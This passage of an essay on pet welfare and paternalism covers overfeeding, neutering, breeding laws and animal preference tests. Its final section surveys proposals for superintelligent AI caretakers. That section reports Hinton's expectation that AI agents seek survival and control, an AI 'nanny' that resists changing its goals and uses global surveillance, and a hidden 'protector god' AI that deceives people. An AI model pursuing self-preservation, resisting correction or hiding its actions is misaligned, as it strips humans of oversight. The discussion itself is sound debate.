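### What owners do with the food bowl

Pet owners have as much control over food as Purina's researchers had, but most don't use it to keep their pets lean. For the Association for Pet Obesity Prevention's *2022 Survey & Data*, American vets scored 59% of dogs and 61% of cats as overweight or obese. Quinn and Quain cite records of 4.9 million dogs from one American chain of animal hospitals, in which 50% of mature dogs were overweight and another 13% were obese. The fuller-fed Labradors averaged 6.7 on the nine-point scale, which is overweight but not obese, so they were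 about as fat as many ordinary pets.

Many owners don't recognize that their pet is overweight. In the American survey, 36% of people with overweight or obese dogs called their dog's condition normal, as did 28% of those with overweight or obese cats. *Pet obesity divide increases between vets and owners*, a Vet Times article, covers a British industry report that classed 50% of dogs and 43% of cats as overweight. Yet only 4% of owners said their pet needed to lose weight, according to MRCVSonline.

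Owners can describe a fat cat's body accurately without concluding that the cat is fat, much as owners of flat-faced dogs report the wheezing but deny the breathing problem. *Diet Formats, Feeding Practices, and Environmental Factors* reports a survey in which about 5,500 cat owners gave their opinion of their cat's weight and also scored its body with a structured tool. Owners had called only 43% of the cats that scored as overweight overweight. The conclusion matters because 91% of owners who thought their overweight cat was overweight had tried to control its weight, compared with 54% of those who thought its weight was ideal.

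Affection for one's own pet can't be the whole explanation. In *Dog Owners' Perceptions of Canine Body Composition*, Gille, Fischer and colleagues (2023) showed Swedish owners photographs of dogs. About half the owners underestimated the overweight dogs, and three-quarters judged normal-weight dogs to be thinner than they were. People who mostly see heavy dogs may have come to regard a heavy dog as normal and a healthy one as thin.

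In *Association between lifespan and body condition in neutered client-owned dogs*, Salt, Morris and colleagues (2019) used the records of 50,787 dogs of 12 breeds at American hospitals. They compared dogs that vets had marked as heavy at every visit in middle age with dogs of normal weight. The heavy dogs died younger in all 12 breeds, but the difference varied. Median lifespan was 13.7 years for heavy Yorkshire terriers and 16.2 for those of normal weight, compared with 12.1 and 12.5 years for German shepherds.

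Overweight Labradors in the hospital records lived about 0.6 years less than those of normal weight, a third of the difference in the feeding trial. One reason may be that Salt and colleagues left out every dog that died before nine and a half, including any that died early because of its weight. The hospitals' software also recorded a dog as normal if the vet entered nothing. The researchers corrected many of these entries, but some heavy dogs probably stayed in the normal group, which would make the gap look smaller. Or eating less may lengthen life largely for reasons other than reduced fat. The hospital records can't show which explanation is right. Owners who let a dog get fat may also neglect it in other ways, and the records can't rule this out. Mars, which sells pet food, owned the hospitals and employed most of the researchers. But dogs fed less also lived longer in the randomised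 trial, and together the two studies make a strong case that overfeeding shortens dogs' lives.

Refusing to feed a begging dog is hard. An owner who gives in only occasionally teaches the dog to keep begging. If the owner then stops giving in altogether, the dog usually begs harder for a while before it gives up, a pattern psychologists call an extinction burst. Quinn and Quain point out that owners may mistake this for real deprivation and feed the dog, which teaches it that begging harder works. Some owners have abandoned diets because they feared the animal "might suffer". In the Association's *New Survey Data* (2026), only one in four dog owners who had tried to slim their dog said it had reached and kept a healthy condition.

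The rule is less clear for cats. Quinn and Quain describe a study at a Sydney practice in which cats with body condition scores of 6 to 8 lived longest, and only the thin and the very fattest died sooner. Illness makes cats lose weight, which could make plumpness look protective when it isn't. Still, an owner who calls a slightly plump cat normal may be doing it no harm. Cutting a cat's food too sharply can also cause a dangerous build-up of fat in its liver, so an owner who applies the lesson from the Labradors, that less food is better, could injure a cat.

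### Better off than a street dog?

Even an overfed pet usually lives far longer than a dog nobody looks after. Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues (2016), in *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans*, followed 364 puppies from 95 litters on the streets of West Bengal, India. Only 19% were still there at seven months.

The other 81% includes puppies that disappeared or that people carried off, which Paul and colleagues counted as dead. Some of these found homes, though most of the ones people took were soon abandoned. Natural causes such as disease accounted for 32% of the losses, or about a quarter of all the puppies born. People accounted for 63%, through traffic, poison, beatings and taking puppies away. Adults don't live long either. *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format* gives the average lifespan of a spayed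 female street dog in India as 3.8 years.

Street dogs can't show how dogs would live without people, because they depend on people even though nobody in particular is responsible for them. They eat kitchen scraps, and *Denning habits of free-ranging dogs reveal preference for human proximity* describes how they raise their puppies in and around human settlements.

Among other things, they lack medicine. A vaccine can prevent parvovirus, a gut infection that often kills puppies. *They Reckon They're Man's Best Friend and I Believe That* found that owners in several Australian Aboriginal communities named parvovirus as a major cause of death among their dogs, although other diseases with similar symptoms probably caused some of those deaths. One family in the study had dressed their Maltese in a nightie and let it sleep in their daughter's bed until a car killed it. Such affection can't protect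 a puppy from parvovirus as a vaccine can, even though the puppy would rather avoid the injection.

The overall effect of veterinary care on lifespan is harder to estimate. *Body weight at 10 years of age and change in body composition* reports that the average age of British dogs rose from 4.8 to 6.0 years over 25 years, and attributes the rise to medicine, nutrition and greater interest from owners. But the average age of living dogs also rises when people buy fewer puppies, so some of the increase may not be due to care.

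Life on the street is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to take in a stray. For someone who already has a dog, a fairer comparison is the life the same dog could have had with the same owner and the same money. The lean littermates come close to showing what that life would have been for the fuller-fed Labradors. The fuller-fed dogs lived to a median of 11.2 years, nearly three times the average for a spayed street dog in India, but most of them had arthritic hips. If outliving a street dog were enough, people could do a dog a great deal of avoidable harm and still count as good owners.

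Everyone falls short of the best possible care, but the comparison covers only improvements the owner could easily make, and giving a dog less food even saves money. People also bred dogs to depend on them, so it is odd to take credit for every year a pet survives beyond what it could manage alone.

Lifespan is also an incomplete measure of welfare. A street dog chooses where it goes and which dogs it spends time with. A pet that lives four times as long but spends most weekdays alone in a flat may still be worse off in those respects.

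### Should a cat stay indoors?

Owners have good reasons to overrule an animal about food, and the animal loses fairly little. The case for keeping a cat indoors is much less clear. It protects the cat from traffic, fights and infections from other cats, such as feline immunodeficiency virus, which spreads mainly through bites. How much this protects the cat depends on where it lives, since a house on a main road is far more dangerous than a farm at the end of a track.

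The harm from keeping cats indoors begins early. Bjørnvad, Mortensen and colleagues (2026), in *Feline obesity is associated with stronger owner attachment*, sent trained veterinary students to examine cats in their homes in Denmark. Of the 192 cats in the analysis, 48% of those kept indoors were heavy or obese, compared with 25% of those that could go out. Ordinary shorthaired cats kept indoors were already at high risk at one year old, while the risk for those that went out started low and rose slowly until about age seven.

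These cats were assessed only once, so the figures can't prove that confinement made them fat. The owners had volunteered through social media, and those with indoor cats may have differed in other ways. But confinement is a likely cause, because a cat in a flat has little to do except eat and sleep. According to Quinn and Quain, free-ranging cats spend 40 minutes to three hours hunting for each rodent they catch, and they eat 8 to 12 small meals over a day and night. An indoor cat is fed from a bowl but still wants to hunt, and Quinn and Quain suggest that some animals eat more to make up for the lost activity.

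Bjørnvad and colleagues also found that owners of heavy cats were more attached to them, scoring an average of 46.8 out of 69 on a standard questionnaire, against 42.8 for other owners. An earlier international survey found no such link. If the link is real, attached owners may give more treats, or cats that stay in all day may become closer to the people they live with.

Owners have their own reasons for keeping a cat indoors. They worry about it less and don't have to deal with the prey it would bring home. Some live several floors up and have no practical choice. But an indoor cat needs a litter tray and someone to play with it, so keeping it in is not always easier. The cat's interests seem to favour staying in where traffic is heavy, provided that the owner gives it something like hunting to do and watches its weight. The case for keeping it in is much weaker beside a quiet field, especially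 if the cat has been outside before and cries at the door to go out again.

### Who gains from neutering?

A dog on a diet still wants food, but a neutered dog mostly stops wanting to mate, because the operation removes the glands whose hormones drive the desire. This spares the dog the frustration of wanting what its owner will never allow, but it also removes any pleasure mating would have given, and the dog can't have an opinion about whether the trade is worthwhile.

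Neutering has both good and bad effects on health. Spaying a female prevents infections of the womb, which are common in older bitches and can kill them. By the end of the Purina trial, vets had spayed most of the females, either to treat disorders of the reproductive system or to keep them comparable with a spayed sibling. But neutered animals gain weight easily. In *Prevalence of canine obesity in the city of São Paulo, Brazil*, 22% of neutered dogs were obese, compared with 6% of intact ones. Owners can prevent much of this weight gain by feeding less, though the surveys of fat pets suggest that many won't.

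*Body weight, gonadectomy, and other risk factors for diagnosis of osteoarthritis* lists neutering practices among the arthritis risk factors that owners can change. Benjamin Hart and colleagues find that the health risks of neutering differ by breed and sex, so neutering every dog at the same age will suit some dogs and harm others. The best age for cats is also uncertain. Quinn and Quain cite British records in which cats neutered at 7 to 12 months were less likely to gain weight than those neutered earlier, but Bjørnvad and colleagues found no difference by age.

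Much of the benefit of neutering goes to someone other than the animal. Owners get a dog that doesn't bleed on the carpet, or a tomcat that is less likely to spray indoors. Neutering also prevents litters, which matters a great deal where four in five puppies disappear within seven months, though that reason concerns the puppies rather than the animal being neutered. A female street dog does benefit herself, because she no longer has to carry and feed litter after litter.

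What is convenient for the owner can also benefit the animal. A cat that sprays indoors may end up in a shelter, so an operation that stops the spraying may let it keep its home. The cat benefits in this way only because its owner would otherwise have got rid of it. Calling the operation purely medical would hide how much it is done to suit people.

### When paternalism works

When overruling an animal's wishes clearly does it good, someone can explain why following them would harm it. A Labrador's appetite doesn't stop when it has eaten enough, and a puppy that squirms away from a vaccination can't know about parvovirus. The case of a cat crying at the door is less clear, because the cat may misjudge the danger of the road but is right that there is more to do outside.

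Good evidence also has to come from the animals themselves. Purina's researchers compared sibling dogs and X-rayed their hips. Owners' impressions could have misled them, because of the caregiver placebo effect and the widespread belief that a heavy dog looks normal.

The claim that overruling an animal is for its own good is easier to trust when the caretaker gains little from the decision. An owner who keeps a dog lean puts up with years of begging, and so has little selfish reason to exaggerate the benefit. When the owner does gain, as with neutering, the animal may gain too, but the claim that the decision is entirely for the animal's sake needs closer checking.

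The decision must also fit the particular animal, and the caretaker has to be willing to change it. A ration that suits a Labrador may be wrong for a cat. An owner who cuts a pet's food too far can increase it the following week when the ribs begin to show, but neutering is permanent, so an owner should want better evidence about that breed and sex before neutering a pet than before reducing its food.

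## What has made owners' care better?

Once a vet has pointed out that a dog is fat, its owner can feed it less. Mistakes that owners don't notice, such as taking pain for old age or thinking a wheeze is normal for a pug, are harder to correct. Pets can't complain to anyone but their owners, so people have had to start every correction. Vets and scientists devised the tests, campaigners and politicians pressed for the laws, and buyers in at least one country bought fewer dogs of some of the unhealthiest breeds.

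### Testing a dog's breathing

Vets at Cambridge developed respiratory function grading, the three-minute exercise test in which a vet, rather than the owner, judges a flat-faced dog's breathing and gives it a BOAS grade from 0 to 3. The vet first listens to the chest to rule out lung disease. In Liu and colleagues' original version, the dog then trots at 4 to 5 miles per hour. The trot matters because a narrow airway may carry enough air for a dog that is standing still. Tomlinson and colleagues describe the aim as hearing the dog both at rest and when it is slightly short of breath.

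According to *BOAS in the Boston Terrier*, the vet listens for stertor, a low-pitched noise like snoring, and stridor, a high-pitched one. The vet rates each from none to severe, and also watches for a heaving belly and for gums turning blue from lack of oxygen. Grades 2 and 3 count as disease.

Kennel clubs use the grades to guide breeding, but some are stricter than others. According to *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland*, the British club advises against breeding from grade 3 dogs, while the Swedish and Norwegian clubs forbid breeding from grades 2 and 3.

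If 25% of a breed is grade 0, 50% grade 1, 20% grade 2 and 5% grade 3, the breed's average grade is 1.05. The Finnish researchers estimated the heritability of the grade at 0.48 in pugs and the two bulldog breeds so, by the breeder's equation, puppies would inherit about half of any difference between their parents' average grade and the breed's.

| Dogs barred from breeding | Parents' average grade | Puppies' average grade |
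| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Grade 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Grades 2 and 3, one parent tested | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Grades 2 and 3, both parents tested | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The proportions are invented, and the lower British heritability estimates would slow all of these changes. But barring only the worst dogs achieves little in any case, because there are so few of them.

Finland shows that a breathing test can reach nearly every litter and still allow most affected dogs to breed. In 2018, when no breed club there required the test, at least one parent had taken it in 17 to 34% of pug, French bulldog and English bulldog litters. By 2022 the clubs had made it compulsory, and the figure was 89 to 100%. But dogs of these breeds only had to pass the exercise part, by walking 1,000 metres in 11 or 12 minutes and recovering within 15. Only 11% of English bulldogs, 4% of French bulldogs and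 3% of pugs failed, although 28%, 22% and 30% respectively had moderate or severe breathing signs. Only about a third of French bulldog and pug litters had two tested parents.

It is still unclear whether breathing has improved in the tested lines. The Finnish researchers wrote in 2024 that the effect of such schemes on the health of any breed was unknown. Ilska and colleagues have since found lower rates of disease in Britain, which is encouraging, but participation was voluntary. A better test would grade all the puppies of graded and ungraded parents, including those whose breeders would rather not bring them in.

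*Anatomical, functional, and blood-born predictors of severity of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome* points out that the Cambridge scheme doesn't check for overheating. In Finland, where vets did take temperatures, 37 of 569 dogs got too hot on the walk, and 19 of those had mild breathing signs or none.

The Finnish researchers think clubs could bar every dog that fails the walk or has moderate or severe breathing signs from breeding without shrinking the gene pool too much. Breeders may object that strict rules leave too few dogs to breed from, and the researchers agree in the case of nostrils, because 71% of the pugs had moderately or severely narrow ones. Barring all of those dogs would mean bringing in other breeds. The Finnish Kennel Club started a crossbreeding programme for French bulldogs in 2023.

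Breeders will also test more willingly if buyers ask them to. Two-thirds of the Danish owners of French bulldogs surveyed by Proschowsky and colleagues had heard of the grading. Of the 300 who wanted the breed again, 79% said they would probably prefer a puppy from graded parents. But they were only answering a survey, and some might change their minds if such a puppy cost more or meant a long wait.

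### Reading pain in a cat's face

Vets have tried to make pain easier to recognise by telling people exactly where to look. An observer using the Feline Grimace Scale checks a cat for flattened ears, squinting, a tense muzzle, whiskers pushed forward and a head held below the shoulders, which all tend to appear when a cat is in pain. The observer gives each sign 0, 1 or 2 points and divides the total by ten.

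*How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals* describes a test in which cats' scores on a facial pain scale fell from 0.72 to 0.44 after pain relief. The drop is good evidence that the scale detects pain, though the cats calming down could explain some of it. The scores after treatment also suggest that many of the cats needed more of the drug, since Evangelista and colleagues, who developed the scale, recommended treating cats that score above 0.39.

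Software can now do some of this work. *Automated landmark-based cat facial analysis and its applications* (Martvel, Lazebnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds 48 points on a cat's face, which would take people too long to do by hand for thousands of pictures. A second program can then use the positions of the points to classify whether the cat is in pain. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology*, a review from August 2026, cites studies of acute pain in which methods based on facial points were about 77% accurate, compared with about 65% for neural networks trained on whole photographs.

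Even at 77% accuracy, most of the software's alarms could be false when it is used at home. Suppose 10 of every 100 pet cats are in pain, and the software is right about 77% of the cats in pain and 77% of the others. It would flag about 8 of the 10 cats in pain, but also about 21 of the other 90, so nearly three in four of its alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm only prompted the owner to call a vet, but not if it led the owner to give the cat a painkiller.

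Programs for laboratory animals score higher. *Faces of time*, an overview from November 2025, describes one that was 94% accurate at detecting pain in mice after training on more than 5,700 images. Laboratory mice look far more alike than pet cats do, which probably helps. For every species, someone first has to decide which animals in the training pictures are in pain, and *From facial expressions to algorithms* lists this among the field's main difficulties. If the people labeling the pictures miss a kind of pain, the software probably will too.

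Grimace scales also work best for acute pain, such as pain after an operation, but owners have the most trouble noticing quiet pain that lasts for months. Cameras that track a cat's posture and movement may be better at detecting that kind of pain. *Automated analysis of feline posture using deep learning and geometric modeling* (Bezerra, Bittencourt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures posture from the side with cheap cameras. The paper presents the system as a future aid to vets' decisions, so it is too early to say whether cats will get treatment sooner.

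### Laws against harmful breeding

Tests help only the dogs whose breeders use them, and campaigners have therefore asked governments and courts to step in.

| Place | Who pressed for it | Main rule | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Ministers, MPs and campaigners | A breeding dog's muzzle must be at least 0.3 times the length of its skull | Stricter since August 2023 |
| Norway | An animal protection charity | No breeding of Cavaliers; English bulldogs only under a set programme | Supreme Court judgment, October 2023 |
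| European Union | Citizens, the Parliament and the Commission | No breeding from dogs or cats with "excessive conformational traits" | In force since August 2026; this ban starts in July 2030 |

The Dutch agriculture minister, Carola Schouten, sent parliament new rules for breeding flat-faced dogs in March 2019, according to DutchNews' *Dutch introduce fitness tests for flat faced dogs before they can breed* (2019). At first, breeders could still use a dog whose muzzle was too short if its mate had a longer skull. Utrecht University's *Criteria for breeding healthy short-nosed dogs* states that this exception ended after four and a half years. The ministry also barred dogs that had needed surgery on their nostrils or soft palate, so surgery no longer helps a dog pass on the shape that made it necessary.

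The rule greatly reduced legal breeding, and according to the Finnish study, breeding of flat-faced dogs in the Netherlands has practically ceased. Some breeders carried on illegally, and NL Times reported the first fine, for breeding from a French bulldog, in September 2023. But families could still buy puppies from abroad. DutchNews (2023) reported that a later minister, Piet Adema, wanted to ban owning such animals, which he said would in effect ban trade and imports too. The Dutch had already seen a similar weakness with tail docking, when people went on showing dogs whose tails a vet had docked legally abroad.

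A Dutch ban on keeping new cats with folded ears or no hair began on 1 January 2026. Nation Thailand's *Netherlands bans new Scottish Fold and Sphynx ownership* (2026) gives the fine as €1,500. The Dutch parliament had also asked for a ban on keeping pugs. Adema's ministry had promised that a ban would affect only new animals and let existing ones live out their lives, which addresses an owner's most obvious objection, that the state might take away a pet they love.

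Breeders have objected more strongly. The French bulldog clubs of America and Canada said that a longer muzzle would eliminate the "essence" of the breed and alter its teeth. The dogs gain nothing from the essence that people value. Pedigree Dogs Exposed (2020), a campaigner's blog, replied that these dogs' teeth are already crammed into jaws too small for them, and cited a veterinary dentist who in 30 years had never seen an entirely normal mouth in a flat-faced dog.

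A better objection is that muzzle length is a poor guide to breathing. It explained little of the variation in breathing among the dogs in Tomlinson and colleagues' study, so a limit on muzzle length will bar some dogs that breathe freely from breeding. But measuring a muzzle is quick, and the result doesn't depend on how the dog feels that day. Very short faces also cause trouble with eyes and teeth. Breeders can meet the standard quickly by crossing breeds. Utrecht University's *Minister wants ban on keeping animals with harmful, external features* shows a mother and son whose skulls differ so much that one generation was enough to meet it.

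In Norway, the correction to dog breeding came through the courts. Under the Animal Welfare Act, quoted in Eurogroup for Animals' *Landmark ruling against unethical dog breeding in Norway*, breeding should produce robust animals that function well and have good health. The Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals, a charity with about 9,000 members, sued the national kennel club, two breed clubs and six breeders under the Act. In 2022, an Oslo court banned the breeding of English bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels. An appeal court later allowed bulldog breeding again.

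The Supreme Court of Norway's *Breeding of the Cavalier King Charles spaniel is a violation* (2023) summarises the judgment that ended the case in October 2023. The court agreed that the charity could sue, which matters because the dogs could not sue for themselves. It held, by three votes to two, that breeding Cavaliers broke the law. It allowed the breeding of English bulldogs if breeders followed a particular programme.

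The court's ruling changed very little for organised bulldog breeders. The Norwegian Kennel Club's *English Bulldogs can still be bred* noted that the health tests the court required were the same as the club's own. Science Norway's *Why Norway has banned the breeding of Cavalier King Charles Spaniels* quotes a professor who thinks the court was wrong to let bulldog breeding continue. In Britain, The Kennel Club objected to the Cavalier ban, arguing that blanket bans fail to separate good breeding from bad and could harm dogs. That argument is fair for a breed with plenty of healthy dogs to choose from, but less convincing for Cavaliers, most of which develop a leaking heart valve if they live long enough.

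### What the European law will cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026) is the EU's first common law on dog and cat welfare. Parliament passed it by 558 votes to 35. Euractiv's *Die erste EU-Verordnung zum Wohlergehen von Hunden und Katzen tritt in Kraft* reports that it came into force on 30 August 2026 and will generally apply from 31 August 2028. It bans mating close relatives and requires breeders to stop breeding from a bitch that has had two caesareans. That could affect many bulldogs, which often need caesareans.

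The ban on extreme body shapes starts later because nobody has yet defined them. The European Commission has until 30 June 2030 to define them, after taking advice from the European Food Safety Authority. If the ban covers only grade 3 breathing, for example, it will have much less effect than if it also covers grade 2. The Commission must also weigh the social and economic effects, so breeders can argue for a loose definition on those grounds. The final text, which the European Parliament and Council signed in June 2026, requires organisers of dog and cat shows to exclude animals with these shapes, which would remove one reward for breeding them.

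Several of the law's measures target evasion. It cites evidence that illegal traders often pose as pet owners and that illegal imports have been rising. From 2031, imported dogs and cats must come from breeders who meet equivalent standards, and travellers will have to register a pet before bringing it in. Every pet dog will need a microchip by 2036 and every cat by 2041. Breeders who sell only one or two litters a year are exempt from many of the housing rules but not from the ban on extreme shapes. An owner who occasionally gives a litter to family or neighbours, without advertising it online, is exempt from the breeding rules. The rules also leave out nearly everything that happens in an ordinary home, including overfeeding.

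Fish get no protection from this law. In *The shape of suffering*, a report for the British charity RSPCA, Brown, Bennett and colleagues (2026) note that breeders give fish exaggerated bodies too, and that the harm is less well documented than in dogs. *Fish Welfare in the Ornamental Trade* describes large gaps in legislation and warns that existing rules may rest on research into salmon and tilapia, although people keep nearly 6,000 species in aquariums.

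Rules on fish bowls have mostly been local. Monza, in Italy, banned round bowls in 2004, and Rome did the same in 2005. Supporters in Monza argued that curved glass distorts a fish's view. The experiments with bettas suggest that lack of space is a better reason, since a half-litre bowl leaves a fish hardly any room to swim. A minimum volume would fit that evidence more closely, because a ban on round bowls still allows a half-litre cube. Inspectors can check the tanks that shops sell more easily than the ones people keep at home.

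A broader rule under discussion, a "positive list" of pets, would allow people to keep only species that experts have assessed and approved. The European Commission published a study of the idea in November 2026. The study includes fish, but it is exploratory and doesn't support any proposal for a law.

### Did warnings change what people bought?

Although vets and charities have warned about flat-faced dogs for years, the French bulldog became the most common breed among young dogs in Britain. In Finland, according to the Finnish study, flat-faced breeds fell from 3.6% of kennel club registrations in 2017 to 2.1% in 2022, possibly because of public discussion.

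Compulsory breathing tests could also explain the fall, by making puppies harder to produce. The breed figures help to separate the two.

| Breed | Registered in 2017 | Last year before a compulsory test | Registered in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French bulldog | 472 | 337 (2021) | 300 |
| Pug | 346 | 209 (2020) | 135 |
| English bulldog | 198 | 121 (2018) | 87 |
| Boston terrier | 264 | No compulsory test | 152 |
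| Shih Tzu | 112 | No compulsory test by 2022 | 115 |

Much of the decline came before the tests were compulsory, and Boston terrier registrations fell by 42% even though the breed had no compulsory test. Total pedigree registrations rose slightly over the period, so Finns were not simply buying fewer pedigree dogs. Shih Tzu registrations fluctuated too much to show a trend, falling to 51 in 2019 before recovering. The decline in the other four breeds fits with buyers responding to warnings about flat-faced dogs.

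Fashion could also explain it, since breeds often become less popular after a boom. About 27% of Finnish dogs aren't registered with the kennel club, so some buyers may have gone to unregistered breeders or bought abroad. Even so, this is better evidence than a survey in which people say they have learned something.

The EU will soon require breeders' online advertisements to carry the warning "An animal is not a toy" and remind buyers of their duty to the animal's health. This general message may put off some impulse buyers, but it doesn't show how well the advertised puppy breathes. A parent's breathing grade would be more useful to someone who has already decided to get a dog.

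### Letting animals choose

Scientists have sometimes changed standards by testing what animals prefer and finding that the experts were wrong. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals, led by the zoologist Roger Brambell, recommended against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages because it looked uncomfortable. Hughes and Black (1973), in *The preference of domestic hens for different types of battery cage floor*, let hens choose, and they preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had favoured. One likely reason is that the fine wire supports the foot at more points.

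Later experimenters measured how hard hens would work for something they wanted. Hens about to lay would push through heavy doors or squeeze through narrow gaps to reach a nest. Such results formed part of the scientific case for a 1999 EU directive that has required every cage for laying hens to contain a nest, a perch and litter since 2012. Egg producers objected to the cost, and many animal advocates objected that a hen with a nest was still in a cage. The experiments could not settle whether hens should be caged at all, because they only showed what hens wanted inside a cage.

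Handling has changed in a similar way. People used to pick up laboratory mice by the tail, which is quick and causes no visible injury. Hurst and West (2010), in *Taming anxiety in laboratory mice*, compared this with scooping mice up in cupped hands or letting them walk into a plastic tunnel. Afterwards they put a hand or a tunnel in the cage and measured how long each mouse spent near it. Mice picked up by the tail kept away, while the others came up to investigate and behaved less anxiously in other tests. Britain's national centre for reducing harm to laboratory animals now recommends tunnels or cupped hands. With practice these methods add little time, though technicians had worried they would take too long.

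Pet fish have gained less, although some laboratory fish have benefited. After research showed that zebrafish like a picture of gravel under the tank, some laboratories began using these pictures routinely, including the lab where Krachni and colleagues tested plastic plants. There is no comparable standard for fish kept at home.

Owners can run a rough version of these experiments themselves. To find out which litter a cat prefers, an owner can fill two trays with different litters, swap their positions every few days in case the cat prefers one corner, and see which litter it uses more over a month.

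## Who proposes that superintelligence should look after us, and how?

A cat can choose between two litter trays only if its owner puts them out. Some AI researchers expect people to depend on machines in a similar way one day, and several have described how such a machine might treat us. Their accounts differ on whose judgement of what is good for us prevails, whether we can overrule it, and whether we are expected to become more capable.

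### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that AI companies should give their models "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doubts that people can dominate such a system, so he wants it to care about them: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

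Hinton has since repeated the proposal, including on Canadian radio in February 2026, according to *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026). Boran quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". He seems to assume that nobody could dismiss a superintelligence anyway, so people should build one they would not need to dismiss. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes his description of the result: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies."

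### Goertzel's nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted a caretaker that would eventually leave. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he worried that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that governments were too slow to stop them. He also thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly. He therefore suggested a mildly superhuman one, about as far above people as people are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots.

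The AI Nanny would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block technologies that threatened this work. It would avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would strongly resist changing its own goals, though it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood those goals. It would have to give up control within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

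Goertzel says he hates bosses and bureaucracies, but he defends the AI Nanny, like government, as an unpleasant necessity. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. But the AI Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, and none of the goals he lists requires people to have become wiser by then. He hopes people will use the time before the handover to work out what future they want, and that some will merge with machines. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold back much smarter AI forever.

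The majority rule gives people less control than it might seem to. The AI itself would predict what they would oppose, and the rule would not protect a minority of 30%. An error in the goals could also last for two centuries. Goertzel concedes that this problem has no perfect solution, because the AI could misunderstand even the instruction to be open-minded.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. Goertzel thinks a nanny would be much easier, because it would not have to preserve its goals while making itself far more intelligent. That would remove one hard problem, but someone would still have to describe human welfare correctly at the start.

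### Yudkowsky's volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, tried to avoid having programmers write that description. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

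Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone. A superintelligence would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together". It would act where those predicted wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on how many people wanted something and how strongly and clearly they wanted it.

Yudkowsky warns that a person helping a friend, Fred, should not guess at Fred's volition beyond the point where Fred would readily agree. People guess badly, and they have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky does not apply the same limit to a superintelligence. He doubts that a genie would be helping Fred by explaining why his wish was dangerous and then granting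 it because he insisted.

Yudkowsky proposes several features meant to stop CEV from running people's lives. It should set a few background rules that people can understand, comparable to laws of nature, and leave the details of individual lives alone. Predicted regret should be a stronger reason to prevent something than predicted approval is to bring something about, though he says in the same essay that this rule might not belong in the starting design. He compares the plan to "emergency first aid" for civilisation. The programmers might also appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no. Later, as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, their direct votes would take over.

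An owner who keeps a Labrador lean is also guessing what the dog would want, but cannot check the guess with the dog. A superintelligence could explain things to people and ask them. But Yudkowsky suspects that an AI carrying out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do harm if it argued with people or even showed them its reasoning, because people need to work out their own philosophies. Withholding its reasoning might protect their independence, but would also make the AI's guesses harder to check.

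The extrapolated wishes might also be unkind. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He still refuses to add a bill of rights, because that would let the programmers decide for everyone, and he expects he would get some of the rights wrong. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to complicated goals.

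### Tegmark's god, dictator and zookeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), though he does not recommend all of them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each one. In three of them, a machine keeps people.

Tegmark's protector god maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny. It hides so well that many doubt it exists. It lets some preventable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal it. The benevolent dictator openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. It divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as one for art and one for religious life. The zookeeper keeps some humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

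If we judge only by feelings, the dictator's subjects might be doing very well. The protector god's people also feel in charge, but that feeling is partly an illusion. A zoo that hides its fences behind bushes gives its animals a similar experience. This may well be better for the animals than a visible fence, although they still can't go any further.

### Russell's uncertain machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would rather have machines defer to people than act as their guardians. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain what those are, and should learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it, because someone who tries to switch it off may know something it doesn't.

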